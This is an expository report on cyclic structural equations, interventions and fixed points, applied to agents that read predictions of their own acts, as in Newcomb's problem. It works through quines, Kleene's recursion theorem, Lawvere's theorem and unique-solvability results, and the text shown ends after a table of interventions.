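# Cyclic structural equations and self-reference: intervening on a computation that depends on its own output

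## Structural equations, interventions and fixed points

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how the parts of a system depend on one another, with one equation for each part. Scientists use such models to work out what would happen under an intervention, which is a change made to one part from outside. In the simplest models, influence runs one way. Rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens braking distances, but neither the road nor the braking distances affect the rain. Other systems contain loops. The price of a product depends on how much of it people supply and demand, and supply and demand depend on the price. A stranger loop occurs in decision theory, the study of rational choice, when an agent's program consults a prediction of its own output and the prediction depends on that output. Equations with a loop can have one solution, several or none, and an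 intervention can move a system from one of these cases to another. Researchers in causal modelling, computability theory and decision theory have given several accounts of what such a system means and what it is to intervene on it.

The American biologist Sewall Wright developed the method in the 1920s, and economists, engineers and social scientists adopted it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to shape its modern form, giving it a precise account of intervention from the 1990s onward.

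### Equations, graphs and solutions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the subject with a gas grill, which three equations describe:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The flame and the meat have matching scales, with the meat running from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other inputs are 0 for no and 1 for yes. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is on and there is meat on the grill, then the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

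Two kinds of variable appear here. Gas level, flame and meat cooked each have an equation of their own, and the usual word for them is endogenous. The knob, the igniter and the other inputs take their values from outside the model and are exogenous. In statistical work the exogenous variables are random, and they then go by the name of noise. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, write the general equation as x_i = f_i(x, e): the value of variable i is a function of the modelled variables x and the noise e. A solution is an assignment of values to the modelled variables that satisfies all the equations at once. (With random noise, the equations must hold with probability one.)

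Every model has a graph, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X makes a difference in the equation for Y. X is then called a parent of Y. Appearing in the equation is not enough. For example, adding "0 × Meat cooked" to the equation for the gas level would not create an arrow from the meat to the gas. A cycle is a path along the arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. A model is cyclic if its graph has a cycle and acyclic otherwise.

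### Intervening on a variable

To intervene on X is to set its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves everything else in working order. Formally, the intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x, where x is a constant, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. This replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The change travels only forward along the arrows, so the meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because its equation does not mention the flame.

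Policies can be modeled the same way. If X is the rent of an apartment, rent control replaces the equation for X with X = r, as *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) points out. The result of an intervention depends on the equations that remain. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, considers a forest where lightning may strike (L) and an arsonist may drop a match (MD). If either is enough to start a forest fire (FF), the equation is FF = max(L, MD), and under do(L = 0) the forest burns exactly when the arsonist drops the match. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD), and the same intervention prevents a fire.

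*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes perfect interventions, such as fixing a variable at a constant, from soft interventions, which alter a variable's equation but may keep some of its dependence on its parents. In this report, do(X = x) always means replacing the equation for X with the constant x.

### Why an acyclic model has exactly one solution

In a model with finitely many variables and no cycle, at least one modelled variable has no modelled parents. Otherwise, a person could walk backward along the arrows forever, and because there are finitely many variables, the walk would eventually revisit one, which would make a cycle. We can list the parentless variable first, delete it from the graph, and repeat the argument on what remains. This gives an ordering in which each variable's equation uses only noise and variables earlier in the list.

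We can now solve the equations in that order. The first contains only noise, so it gives exactly one value. Substituting that value into the second equation gives the next value, and so on to the end of the list. Because each step gives exactly one value, the system has exactly one solution.

An acyclic model still has exactly one solution after an intervention. Replacing the equation for X by a constant deletes the arrows into X and adds none, so the old ordering of the variables still works. Bongers and colleagues prove that acyclic models have exactly one solution and that interventions preserve this, for variables of any ordinary kind and interventions on any set of variables. Most users of causal models therefore never need to ask whether do(X = x) has a definite result.

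### Cycles and fixed points

The argument fails at its first step when there is a cycle, because no variable in the loop can come before the others. The equations still make sense as simultaneous equations. With the noise held fixed, their right-hand sides define a single function F, which takes a complete assignment of values x and returns the assignment that the right-hand sides produce from it. Then x solves the system exactly when F(x) = x, meaning that x is a fixed point of F. A function can have one fixed point, many or none.

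Bongers and colleagues give a very simple example with two real numbers, x1 and x2, where x1 = x2 and x2 = x1. Any pair of equal numbers is a solution. If the first equation is instead x1 = x2 + 1, there is no solution, because x1 would have to exceed itself by one.

Cyclic equations can still have exactly one solution. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern gives the example of two variables with the possible values −1, 0 and 1 and the equations X = Y and Y = −X. Substitution gives X = −X, so the only solution is X = Y = 0. There is also exactly one solution after an intervention on either variable. But cyclic equations do not guarantee a unique solution in general, so a modeller who needs that guarantee has to add conditions on the equations.

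A loop of this kind is usually taken to represent an equilibrium. Halpern gives the examples of supply and demand and of rabbit and wolf populations, where each quantity responds to the other and a solution is a state in which both can stay constant. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes a related reading, in which each equation is an update rule that computes a variable's next value from the present values of the others, and the fixed points of interest are those on which the process settles. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, goes further and treats apparently instantaneous cycles in a broad class of physical systems as artefacts of leaving time out of the description. These readings suit markets and hormones well, but it is less clear that they suit an agent and a predictor, where there may be only one prediction and one act, and no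 process that settles.

### An agent that reads a prediction of itself

Let A be the agent's act and P the prediction of that act, each either 0 or 1. The predictor is perfectly accurate, so P = A. The agent's program reads the prediction before it produces the act, so A = g(P) for some function g. There are four functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}, and therefore four programs. Two are constant, with A = 1 or A = 0 whatever the prediction. The copying program outputs the predicted act, so A = P. The contrary program outputs the opposite, so A = 1 − P.

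The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take one large box or take it together with a small box that holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Let A be the agent's choice and P the prediction, each equal to 1 for one box and 0 for both. The payoff in dollars is then 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A), which matches the four outcomes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*: if the prediction was one box, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000; if the prediction was both, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000.

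In Nozick's version the large box is opaque, so the agent cannot see the prediction P and can run only the two constant programs out of the four. If the boxes are transparent, the agent can learn P by looking at the large box, and can run any of the four. Substituting P = A into A = g(P) gives A = g(A), so the solutions are the fixed points of g.

| Program | Equation for A | What the agent does | Solutions (A, P) | Payoff |
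|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | A = 1 | always takes one box | (1, 1) | $1,000,000 |
| Constant 0 | A = 0 | always takes both | (0, 0) | $1,000 |
| Copying | A = P | takes one box if the large box is full, both if it is empty | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Contrary | A = 1 − P | takes both boxes if the large box is full, one if it is empty | none | none defined |

The constant programs behave well because P makes no difference to A, so the graph has a single arrow, from A to P, and the model is acyclic. The copying program is Halpern's other two-variable example, X = Y and Y = X with values 0 and 1, with the variables renamed. Either prediction would come true, and the equations do not determine whether the agent gets the million. For the contrary program, both predictions fail, because the agent takes both boxes if the predictor fills the large box and only the large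 box if the predictor leaves it empty. This program can be written in one line, but any predictor that must show it a prediction will be wrong, so a perfectly accurate predictor of this kind cannot exist.

The loop arises because the rule P = A requires the predictor to match what the agent actually does after seeing the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version with transparent boxes, due to Gary Drescher, in which the predictor fills the large box if the agent *would* leave the small one behind on seeing both boxes full. This rule is P = g(1), which has a definite value for every program. The contrary program would take both boxes on seeing them full, so the predictor leaves the large box empty, and the agent then takes only that empty box and gets nothing. The outcome is bad for the agent but consistent.

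### Setting the act

The intervention do(A = 1) replaces the program's equation, so the system becomes A = 1, P = A. Its only solution is (1, 1), with a payoff of $1,000,000. Under do(A = 0) the only solution is (0, 0), with a payoff of $1,000. This holds for all four programs, because their models differ only in the equation that the intervention replaces. The contrary program's own model has no solution, but the intervened model has one in either case. Under do(A = 1), the agent takes one box while seeing that it is full, which the contrary program never does.

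Setting the prediction also breaks the loop. Under do(P = 1), the contrary program takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000. The prediction is then wrong, which is possible because the intervention removes the equation P = A.

The calculation for do(A = 1) also assumes that the prediction changes with the act. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it causes, would reject this assumption because the predictor has finished before the agent chooses. On their view, P = A describes a correlation and should not be kept as a causal equation when A changes. The arithmetic above does not settle whether they are right, because the dispute is about which equations belong in the model and which of them an intervention should change.

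The good behaviour of the two-variable model does not carry over to larger ones. Setting A works in that model because it replaces the equation for A, which breaks the only cycle. An intervention on another variable can leave the cycle intact and change the number of solutions. Suppose the agent has a switch S, normally off, and the equations are S = 0, A = S × (1 − P) and P = A. With the switch off, the agent takes both boxes, and (0, 0) is the only solution for A and P. Under do(S = 1), the second equation becomes A = 1 − P, and there is no solution. If the second equation is A = S × P instead, the same intervention increases the number of solutions from one to two.

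Bongers and colleagues give an example with real-valued variables in which it is harder to foresee that an intervention will leave the equations without a solution. Three of its five equations are x2 = x1 + x3 + x4 + e1, x3 = −x4 + e2 and x4 = x2 + e2. Without intervention, the −x4 in x3 cancels the x4 in the first equation, so x2 = x1 + e1 + e2. Setting x3 to 1 removes this cancellation. Substituting for x4 then turns the first equation into x2 = x2 + (x1 + 1 + e1 + e2), which has no solution unless the bracketed sum is zero. Also setting x4 to 1 breaks the remaining loop between x2 and x4 and makes the system solvable again.

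So the rule for intervening, which is to replace one equation and keep the rest, is as clear in a cyclic model as in an acyclic one. But the rule yields a new set of equations, and an agent needs values to compare its options, so we also need to know what the equations mean when they have no solution or several.

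## How a program comes to depend on its own output

The equations A = g(P) and P = A describe an agent that reads a correct prediction of its own act, but they do not explain how a real program could consult such a prediction. A predictor needs something to work from, most obviously the agent's source code, so an agent that runs the predictor on itself needs that code too. A program can easily obtain its own source code without special access to files or memory, even though it would have to be longer than itself to contain a complete copy.

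### Programs that print themselves

This line of Python prints exactly its own text:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores a string, s, which is a template for the whole line. The second half fills in the template using the expression s%s, which inserts s into itself, and prints the result. The inserted string replaces the marker %r, with quotation marks around it, and %% becomes a single percent sign. The string does not need to contain a copy of itself, because it has a gap where the copy will go. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, describes a program of this design and notes that the program never opens its own source file.

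A program that can rebuild its own text can do other things with it besides printing. Suppose that predict is a function that takes the text of a program and returns a prediction, 0 or 1, of what the program will print. Then this is the contrary program:

```
s='s=%r;me=s%%s;print(1-predict(me))';me=s%s;print(1-predict(me))
```

The program rebuilds its own text, stores it as `me`, runs the predictor on it and prints the opposite of the prediction. Removing "1-" in both places gives the copying program, which prints the prediction itself.

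### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved his second recursion theorem, which shows that programs in any general-purpose programming language can use their own source code. Moschovakis writes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene gave the complete proof in the last two lines of a section of a short note.

To state the theorem, we number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φ_e for the function that program e computes. If program e never halts on input z, then φ_e(z) is undefined. A computable transformation f of programs is a procedure that always halts and turns each program number into a program number. The theorem is that for every such f, there is a program e with φ_e = φ_{f(e)}. This means that programs e and f(e) halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there, so however we mechanically alter programs, at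 least one will behave the same after the alteration as before.

The proof uses two ordinary facts. An interpreter can run any program given its number, and a compiler can write a fixed value into a program's text. Higuchi gives the argument in this form:

1. For each number x, write a program q(x) that does the following on input z. It runs program x on the input x. If that halts with some output v, it then runs program v on z.
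2. The procedure q always halts, because it only writes the program and does not run it. And if program x does halt on x with output v, then q(x) behaves like program v.
3. Applying q and then f is also a procedure that always halts, so some program b computes it. Running b on its own number gives φ_b(b) = f(q(b)).
4. Let e = q(b). Program b halts on b with output f(q(b)), which is f(e). So e behaves like program f(e).

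The construction is called diagonal because it runs program x on input x. In a table of every program's output on every input, these entries would lie along the diagonal.

The theorem lets a program use its own number in any calculation. Let Q be a program with two inputs, x and z, and let f(x) be the number of the program that runs Q with its first input fixed at x. Applied to f, the theorem gives a program e that outputs Q(e, z) on every input z. If Q(x, z) = x, then e outputs its own number. If Q(x, z) = 1 − H(x), where H is a predictor, then e is the contrary program for H. Higuchi also proves a version of the theorem with a parameter, which implies that a single procedure can write the contrary program for any predictor it is given.

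### Why no predictor is right about every program

Let H be a predictor that always halts with 0 or 1, and let D be its contrary program. If H(D) = 1, then D outputs 0, and if H(D) = 0, then D outputs 1. H is wrong about D in both cases. D always halts, because it only runs H, which always halts, and subtracts the result from 1. So no predictor that always halts can be right about every program, even among programs that always halt and output 0 or 1.

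There is nothing paradoxical about actually running D. H and the text of D are both fixed, so H(D) is a particular number, and the equations are P = H(D) and A = 1 − P. These have no cycle and exactly one solution, in which the prediction is false. The cycle appears only if we replace P = H(D) with the accuracy requirement P = A. (Whether the failure to meet it is the predictor's fault or the agent's is a separate question.)

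A predictor can also create a cycle by simulating the agent. Suppose H works by running the program it is given and reporting the output. H is right about every program that halts. But when H is given D, it starts D, which starts H on D, which starts D again, and so on without end, so H never returns a prediction for D.

This result is closely related to the halting problem, which asks for a program that always halts and correctly determines whether any given program halts on any given input. If we had such a halting tester, we could build a predictor that first tests whether the agent's program halts. If it does, the predictor runs it and reports the output, and otherwise the predictor answers 0. This predictor would always halt and be right about every program that outputs 0 or 1. The contrary program shows that no such predictor can exist, so there is no halting tester either. The usual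 direct proof, which Higuchi also gives, uses a variation on the contrary program that halts if the tester reports that it will run forever, and runs forever if the tester reports that it will halt.

A predictor cannot always answer even easier questions about a program, such as whether it will ever output 1. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* proves this using the recursion theorem. Suppose program a has the property and program b lacks it. The recursion theorem lets us write a program that runs a proposed test for the property on itself, then behaves like b if the result is yes and like a if the result is no, so the test is wrong about this program. Rice's theorem does not apply to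 properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain character. A predictor can therefore be right about many particular agents by recognising how their programs are written.

### A fixed point of behaviour is not a solution for the output

Kleene's theorem provides a fixed point for every computable transformation of programs, yet A = 1 − A has no solution. These facts are compatible because the theorem guarantees a program that behaves the same as its transformed version, not an output value that the transformation leaves unchanged. Higuchi illustrates the difference with f(n) = n + 1. No number equals itself plus one, but the theorem guarantees that two programs with consecutive numbers compute the same function.

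Let f(x) be the program that runs x and outputs 1 minus the result. The theorem gives a program e that behaves like f(e). If e halted with output v, then f(e) would output 1 − v, so v would have to equal 1 − v. No output satisfies this equation, so e never halts. Neither does f(e), so the two behave alike and the theorem still holds.

The copying case is more surprising. Let f(x) be the program that runs x and outputs the result unchanged. The output equation is now A = A, which both 0 and 1 solve, and every program is a fixed point of f. But the program e that the proof constructs begins by computing f(e) and then runs it, and f(e) runs e, which starts the process again. It never halts, although its output equation has two solutions. So we cannot find out how many solutions the equations have by running a program that simulates itself, because the contrary and copying programs both run forever.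 (One of the accounts discussed later treats running forever as a value in its own right.)

### Lawvere's theorem

William Lawvere showed in 1969 that many diagonal arguments have a common form. Yanofsky restates Lawvere's theorem for ordinary sets and functions. The restated theorem concerns a table whose rows and columns have the same labels and whose entries come from some set of values. If every possible way of assigning one of these values to each column appears as a row, then every function from the set of values to itself has a fixed point.

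To prove this, apply g to each entry on the diagonal. This gives one value for each column, so by assumption the result is some row r. Its entry in column r is both the diagonal entry of row r and g applied to that entry, so g leaves this value unchanged.

On the values 0 and 1, negation sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so it has no fixed point. It follows that no table of zeros and ones contains every possible row. As an illustration, suppose a predictor fills in the following table of what three programs will output when given each other's texts:

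| Program | Given a's text | Given b's text | Given c's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, and reversing each entry gives 1, 0, 1. This differs from row a in the first column, row b in the second and row c in the third. Adding a row for a program that behaves this way does not complete the table, because the new row requires a new column, which has its own diagonal entry. If the predictor always halts, some program computes the reversed diagonal of the full table, and the predictor must be wrong about what that program does when given its own text as input.

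For ordinary sets, the theorem is mainly useful as an impossibility result, as *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) points out. Higuchi proves that a table can contain every possible row only if there is just one value to put in it, so adding a third value, such as "meaningless", does not make such a table possible. Yanofsky gives a function on these three values that has no fixed point. It sends "true" to "false", and sends both "false" and "meaningless" to "true".

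The theorem can still produce fixed points if we restrict which functions we allow. Yanofsky derives Kleene's theorem this way, using a table whose entries are computable functions that may be undefined on some inputs. Reversing a program's output does have a fixed point among these functions, namely the function that is undefined everywhere. No program can detect that another program will run forever and output 1 in response, so the three-valued counterexample does not arise. A similar construction with sentences in place of programs gives sentences that refer to their own provability.

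### Which patterns of dependence can produce a paradox

An acyclic model with finitely many variables always has exactly one solution. *Dangerous Reference Graphs and Semantic Paradoxes* (Rabern, Rabern and Macauley, 2013) examines which patterns of dependence can lead to no solution or more than one. It considers sentences that refer to one another, where a rule determines each sentence's truth value from those of the sentences it mentions. An assignment of truth values that satisfies all the rules is called acceptable, and is a solution in the sense used here. A set of sentences is paradoxical if it has no solution and hypodoxical if it has more than one.

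The standard examples of self-reference match the programs from Newcomb's problem. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", has the equation L = 1 − L, and the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", has T = T. In Jourdain's paradox, the first of two sentences is true exactly when the second is false, and the second is true exactly when the first is true. The two sentences have the same equations as the contrary program and its accurate predictor, A = 1 − P and P = A.

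Rabern and colleagues show that a finite graph of references can support a paradox if and only if it contains a directed cycle, and that the same condition determines whether it can support a hypodox. In a single loop where each sentence either copies or negates the next, an odd number of negations leaves no solution and an even number leaves two. Adding sentences that only copy doesn't change the number of solutions, so a predictor that passes its prediction through ten messengers has the same problem as one that delivers it directly. The graph shows only what is possible. The liar and the truth-teller have the same graph, so we need the equations to tell whether we have a paradox or a hypodox.

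Infinite systems can be paradoxical without a cycle. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example is an endless list of sentences, each of which is true exactly when all later ones are false. If one of them is true, all later sentences are false, including the next one. But all the sentences after the next one are also false, which makes the next one true, a contradiction. So every sentence in the list is false. But then all the sentences after the first are false, which makes the first one true, again a contradiction.

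Rabern and colleagues prove that a paradoxical system without cycles must contain infinitely many sentences that each refer to infinitely many sentences. So an endless chain of simulations in which each level depends only on the next must have a solution. If we treat every level of the contrary program's self-simulation as a separate variable, with A0 = 1 − A1, A1 = 1 − A2 and so on, the system has two solutions, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whereas A = 1 − A has none. In both solutions, each simulation gives the wrong answer about the level above it.

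The general infinite case is still unsolved. Rabern and Rabern (2021), in *Structural Fixed-Point Theorems*, restate the problem in terms of functions rather than sentences, asking which graphs allow a function with no fixed point. They suggest that the answer may depend on the axioms of set theory. Schlechta (2018), in *Remarks on an Article by Rabern et al*, disproves a conjecture from the 2013 paper that a graph can support a paradox exactly when every graph obtained from it by merging points can. *Reference Digraphs of Non-Self-Referential Paradoxes* asks whether Yablo's pattern underlies every paradox without a cycle, as the liar's pattern underlies every finite one. The finite result covers an agent and a predictor with finitely many variables, so these open questions do not affect them.

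### Agents and predictors with limited time

A universal predictor is impossible only because agents can run without a time limit. Suppose instead that every agent has t steps to answer, and its answer counts as 0 if it has not finished by then. A predictor with more time can run any such agent for t steps and report the result. This predictor always halts, and its predictions about these agents are always correct.

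The contrary program no longer defeats this predictor. To reverse the prediction, the program would have to run the predictor to the end, but the predictor needs more steps than the program because it simulates the program. The program runs out of time and its answer is 0, which the predictor correctly reports.

If the agent has more time than the predictor, the agent has the advantage instead. Suppose the predictor always answers within T steps. An agent with a few more than T steps can rebuild its own text, run the predictor on it, and do the opposite of what it predicts. So a predictor with a time limit can be right about every agent with a sufficiently shorter limit, but not about every agent with a slightly longer one.

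Extra computing time helps a predictor only if the agent has to work out the prediction for itself. With transparent boxes, the contrary program can read the prediction off the large box and do the opposite in one step.

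## Requiring exactly one solution under every intervention

The simplest way to deal with equations that have no solution, or several, is to exclude them. On this view, a cyclic model is acceptable only if its equations have exactly one solution before and after any intervention. Kalinin traces the idea to the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold and the philosopher Peter Spirtes, who interpreted cyclic equations by requiring a unique stable fixed point. Bongers and colleagues worked out the general theory, which includes a precise test for whether an intervention has a definite result. We can apply this test to an agent's choice between acts.

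### Defining a model apart from its solutions

Definitions of a model commonly require its equations to have a unique solution. Bongers and colleagues drop this requirement, so their models may or may not have a solution. They define a model as the modelled variables, the noise variables, the possible values of each, the equations, and the probability distribution of the noise.

The advantage is that do(X = x) then makes sense in every model. The intervention only changes an equation, so the result is always another model, even if it has no solution or several, as *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) points out. This is useful for the contrary program, because its equations have no solution until we intervene and would not count as a model if we required one.

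The definition also means that the order of interventions does not matter. In the five-variable example from the first section, setting x3 to 1 leaves no solution, but setting x4 to 1 as well restores one. If we banned unsolvable models, we could set x4 first and x3 second, but not the other way around.

### Solving part of a model

Let O be a set of modelled variables. The inputs to the equations for O are the noise and the variables outside O that appear in them. A solution function for O takes these inputs and returns values for the variables in O that satisfy the equations.

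A model is solvable with respect to O if there is a solution function for O. It is uniquely solvable with respect to O if, in addition, no other outputs satisfy the equations. Both definitions allow exceptions for noise values that have probability zero in total. (The solution function must also be measurable, which roughly means that its outputs have well-defined probabilities when its inputs are random.)

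We don't have to construct the function to know that it exists. Bongers and colleagues prove that a model is uniquely solvable with respect to O if and only if the equations for O have exactly one joint solution for almost every value of the noise and every setting of the other variables.

The words "every setting" are easy to underestimate, because they include settings that would never occur without an intervention. One of the paper's examples has standard normal noise and these equations:

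- x1 = e1
- x2 = e2
- x3 = x1 × x4 + e3
- x4 = x2 × x3 + e4

Substituting the last equation into the third gives x3 × (1 − x1 × x2) = x1 × e4 + e3. The product x1 × x2 equals 1 with probability zero, so the whole model has exactly one solution. But if we set x1 and x2 to 1, the other equations become x3 = x4 + e3 and x4 = x3 + e4, which contradict each other unless e3 + e4 is zero. Bongers and colleagues describe this model as uniquely solvable with respect to every subset, but it fails their own criterion for the subset {x3, x4}. It would meet the criterion if x1 and x2 could only take values strictly between −1 and 1.

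In an earlier draft, Bongers and colleagues suggest a more intuitive reading: unique solvability with respect to O means that there is exactly one solution whenever we intervene on everything outside O. This matches the definition exactly if every variable has finitely many possible values. It can differ slightly with continuous variables, because the exceptional noise values may depend on the values we set.

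### One solution before the intervention is not enough

We might hope that a model with exactly one solution would still have exactly one after an intervention. Bongers and colleagues give a counterexample with two real-valued variables and no noise. Write [x1 = 0] for the number that is 1 if x1 is zero and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

- x1 = x1 + x1² − x2 + 1
- x2 = x2 × (1 − [x1 = 0]) + 1

Subtracting x1 from both sides of the first equation gives x2 = x1² + 1. If x1 is not zero, the second equation becomes x2 = x2 + 1, which is impossible. If x1 is zero, it becomes x2 = 1, which agrees with the first equation. So the only solution is (0, 1).

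The intervention do(x1 = c), with c nonzero, removes the first equation and turns the second into x2 = x2 + 1, which has no solution. Under do(x2 = c), the remaining condition is x1² = c − 1, which has two solutions, x1 = ±√(c − 1), if c is above 1 and none if c is below 1. The original system has exactly one solution only because each equation rules out values that the other allows, and an intervention removes one of the equations.

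In the language of subsets, the model is uniquely solvable with respect to {x1, x2} but not with respect to {x1} or {x2}. Passing the test for small sets doesn't guarantee passing it for large ones either. The copying program's model is uniquely solvable with respect to {A} and {P}, but has two solutions for {A, P}. Even overlapping sets can conflict, as in another example from the paper:

- x1 = x1 × (1 − [x2 = 1]) + 1
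- x2 = x2
- x3 = x3 × (1 − [x2 = −1]) + 1

The equations for x1 and x2 have exactly one joint solution, in which x2 = 1. The equations for x2 and x3 also have exactly one, but there x2 = −1, so all three equations together have no solution.

### Simple models

Bongers and colleagues therefore define a simple model as one that is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. All acyclic models are simple, and so are some cyclic ones.

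A simple model stays simple after an intervention. Suppose we intervene on some of the variables, and let O be any set of variables. The variables in O that we have set are constants. The other variables in O keep their old equations, which have exactly one joint solution for every setting of the remaining variables, including the settings we have imposed. So O still has exactly one solution for every setting of the variables outside it. Since O can contain all the variables, a simple model has exactly one solution under every intervention.

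The paper's example of a simple cyclic model is a row of masses connected by springs between two walls. With two masses, three identical springs and walls 3 metres apart, each mass rests midway between its neighbours. The positions satisfy Q1 = Q2/2 and Q2 = (Q1 + 3)/2, so the masses rest at 1 metre and 2 metres. If we hold the first mass at 2 metres, the second moves to 2.5 metres.

A simple cyclic model can also describe an agent that reads an accurate prediction of itself, if the agent has more than two possible acts. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) gives the equations a = 2b mod 3 and b = a, where both variables can be 0, 1 or 2. Let a be the act and b the prediction. The agent chooses 0 if the prediction is 0, 2 if it is 1, and 1 if it is 2. Only the prediction 0 comes true, so the equations have exactly one solution,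 even though the agent would defy the other two predictions.

This doesn't work with two acts, because only the constant programs then have exactly one solution, and their models have no cycle.

Twelve variables have 4,095 non-empty subsets, but Bongers and colleagues prove that it is enough to test the loops. A loop is either a single variable or a set in which arrows within the set lead, directly or through other variables, from each variable to every other. Suppose a prediction passes through ten messengers on its way to the agent, so that the agent, the predictor and the messengers form a ring of twelve variables. The only loops are the twelve single variables and the whole ring. The single variables pass because none depends directly on itself, so only the ring remains to be tested. Therefore, if a single ring makes up the entire model, having exactly one solution before an intervention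 guarantees exactly one afterwards.

The guarantee can fail if a variable outside the ring affects it, as the switch S does when it turns on the contrary program in the first section. The loop {A, P} has exactly one solution while the switch is off but none when S = 1, so that model isn't simple.

### Linear equations and contractions

If the equations are linear, we can test a subset O by computing a determinant. Let B be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of x_j in the equation for x_i, and let B_O be the matrix containing only the rows and columns of B that belong to O. Bongers and colleagues show that the model is uniquely solvable with respect to O exactly when I − B_O is invertible, where I is the identity matrix. This means that the determinant of I − B_O is not zero.

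For the pair x1 = a × x2 + e1 and x2 = b × x1 + e2, the determinant is 1 − ab, so the model is simple unless ab = 1. In the five-variable example, the determinant for {x2, x3, x4} is 1, so these equations have exactly one solution. Setting x3 leaves {x2, x4}, where both coefficients are 1 and the determinant is zero, so the remaining equations no longer have exactly one solution.

*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* proves a sufficient condition for a model to be simple that also covers non-linear equations. Let f(x, e) be the assignment that the right-hand sides produce from the assignment x and the noise e. The condition is that f is a contraction in x, meaning that there is a number κ below 1 such that, for any assignments x and y and any noise e, the distance between f(x, e) and f(y, e) is at most κ times the distance between x and y. Banach's fixed-point theorem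 states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point if the space of assignments is complete. If we hold the variables outside a subset O fixed, the equations for O are still a contraction with the same κ, so the theorem applies to every subset and the model is simple.

The condition is stronger than necessary. If a = b = 2 in the linear pair, then 1 − ab = −3, so the model is simple even though its equations double distances instead of shrinking them. The paper acknowledges that many realistic feedback systems may violate the condition in places and still have unique equilibria.

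The contraction condition is useless for yes-or-no acts and predictions. Changing one variable from 0 to 1 moves the assignment by a distance of 1, so a contraction must move the output by less than 1. Since the outputs are also zeros and ones, they cannot change at all, and the condition holds only if no variable depends on any other.

A simple model is guaranteed to have exactly one solution only under interventions that fix variables at constants. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on discovering cyclic causes from data, notes that a model may not remain simple under soft interventions. In the linear pair with a = b = 0.5, for example, multiplying b by 4 makes ab equal to 1, so the pair no longer has exactly one solution. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* proves that a contraction remains a contraction if we multiply the right-hand sides of its equations by factors between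 −1 and 1 and add constants.

The distinction matters for agents because rewriting an agent's program is different from setting its output. Replacing a constant program with the contrary program turns a simple model into one with no solution, but setting the output of either program leaves exactly one solution.

### Comparing acts

To compare its acts, an agent only needs do(A = a) to have exactly one solution for each available act a, which is weaker than requiring the model to be simple. Bongers and colleagues do not discuss decisions, but by their results, the model must be uniquely solvable with respect to every node except the decision node for this to hold. This condition does not involve the decision node's own equation, so the agent's program can be anything.

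If the condition holds, a solution function g(a, e) gives the values of all the other variables for each act a and noise value e. The value of act a is then the payoff at a and g(a, e), averaged over the noise.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs with probability 0.1, so that P = A when e = 0 and P = 1 − A when e = 1. Each combination of act and noise gives exactly one prediction. Under do(A = 1), the large box is full with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff is $900,000. Under do(A = 0), it is full with probability 0.1, so the expected payoff is $100,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. These numbers are the same for all four programs. As before, the calculation assumes that the prediction changes with the act.

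When the agent copies the prediction and there is no intervention, the same model has two solutions for e = 0 and none for e = 1, because a prediction that the agent copies cannot be wrong. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* discusses this pair of equations. If errors had probability one half, the average number of solutions would be one, a property the paper calls "averagely uniquely solvable". This is weaker than unique solvability, which requires exactly one solution for almost every noise value. We can still compare the acts, because do(A = a) removes the copying equation.

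Conversely, a model can have exactly one solution and still give no way to compare the acts. Suppose an agent copies a report, so A = P, and also forecasts the report correctly, so S = P. The report is 1 if the forecast and the act differ and 0 if they are the same, so P = S xor A. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives P = P xor P = 0, so all three variables must be 0. The table shows what happens when we set each variable in turn.

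| Intervention | Remaining equations | Solutions (A, S, P) |
|---|---|---|
| None | A = P, S = P, P = S xor A | (0, 0, 0) |
| do(A = 0) | S = P, P = S | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) |
| do(A = 1) | S = P, P = 1 − S | none |
| do(S = 0) | A = P, P = A | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) |
| do(S = 1) | A = P, P = 1 − A | none |
| do(P = 0) | A = 0, S = 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| do(P = 1) | A = 1, S = 1 | (1, 1, 1) |

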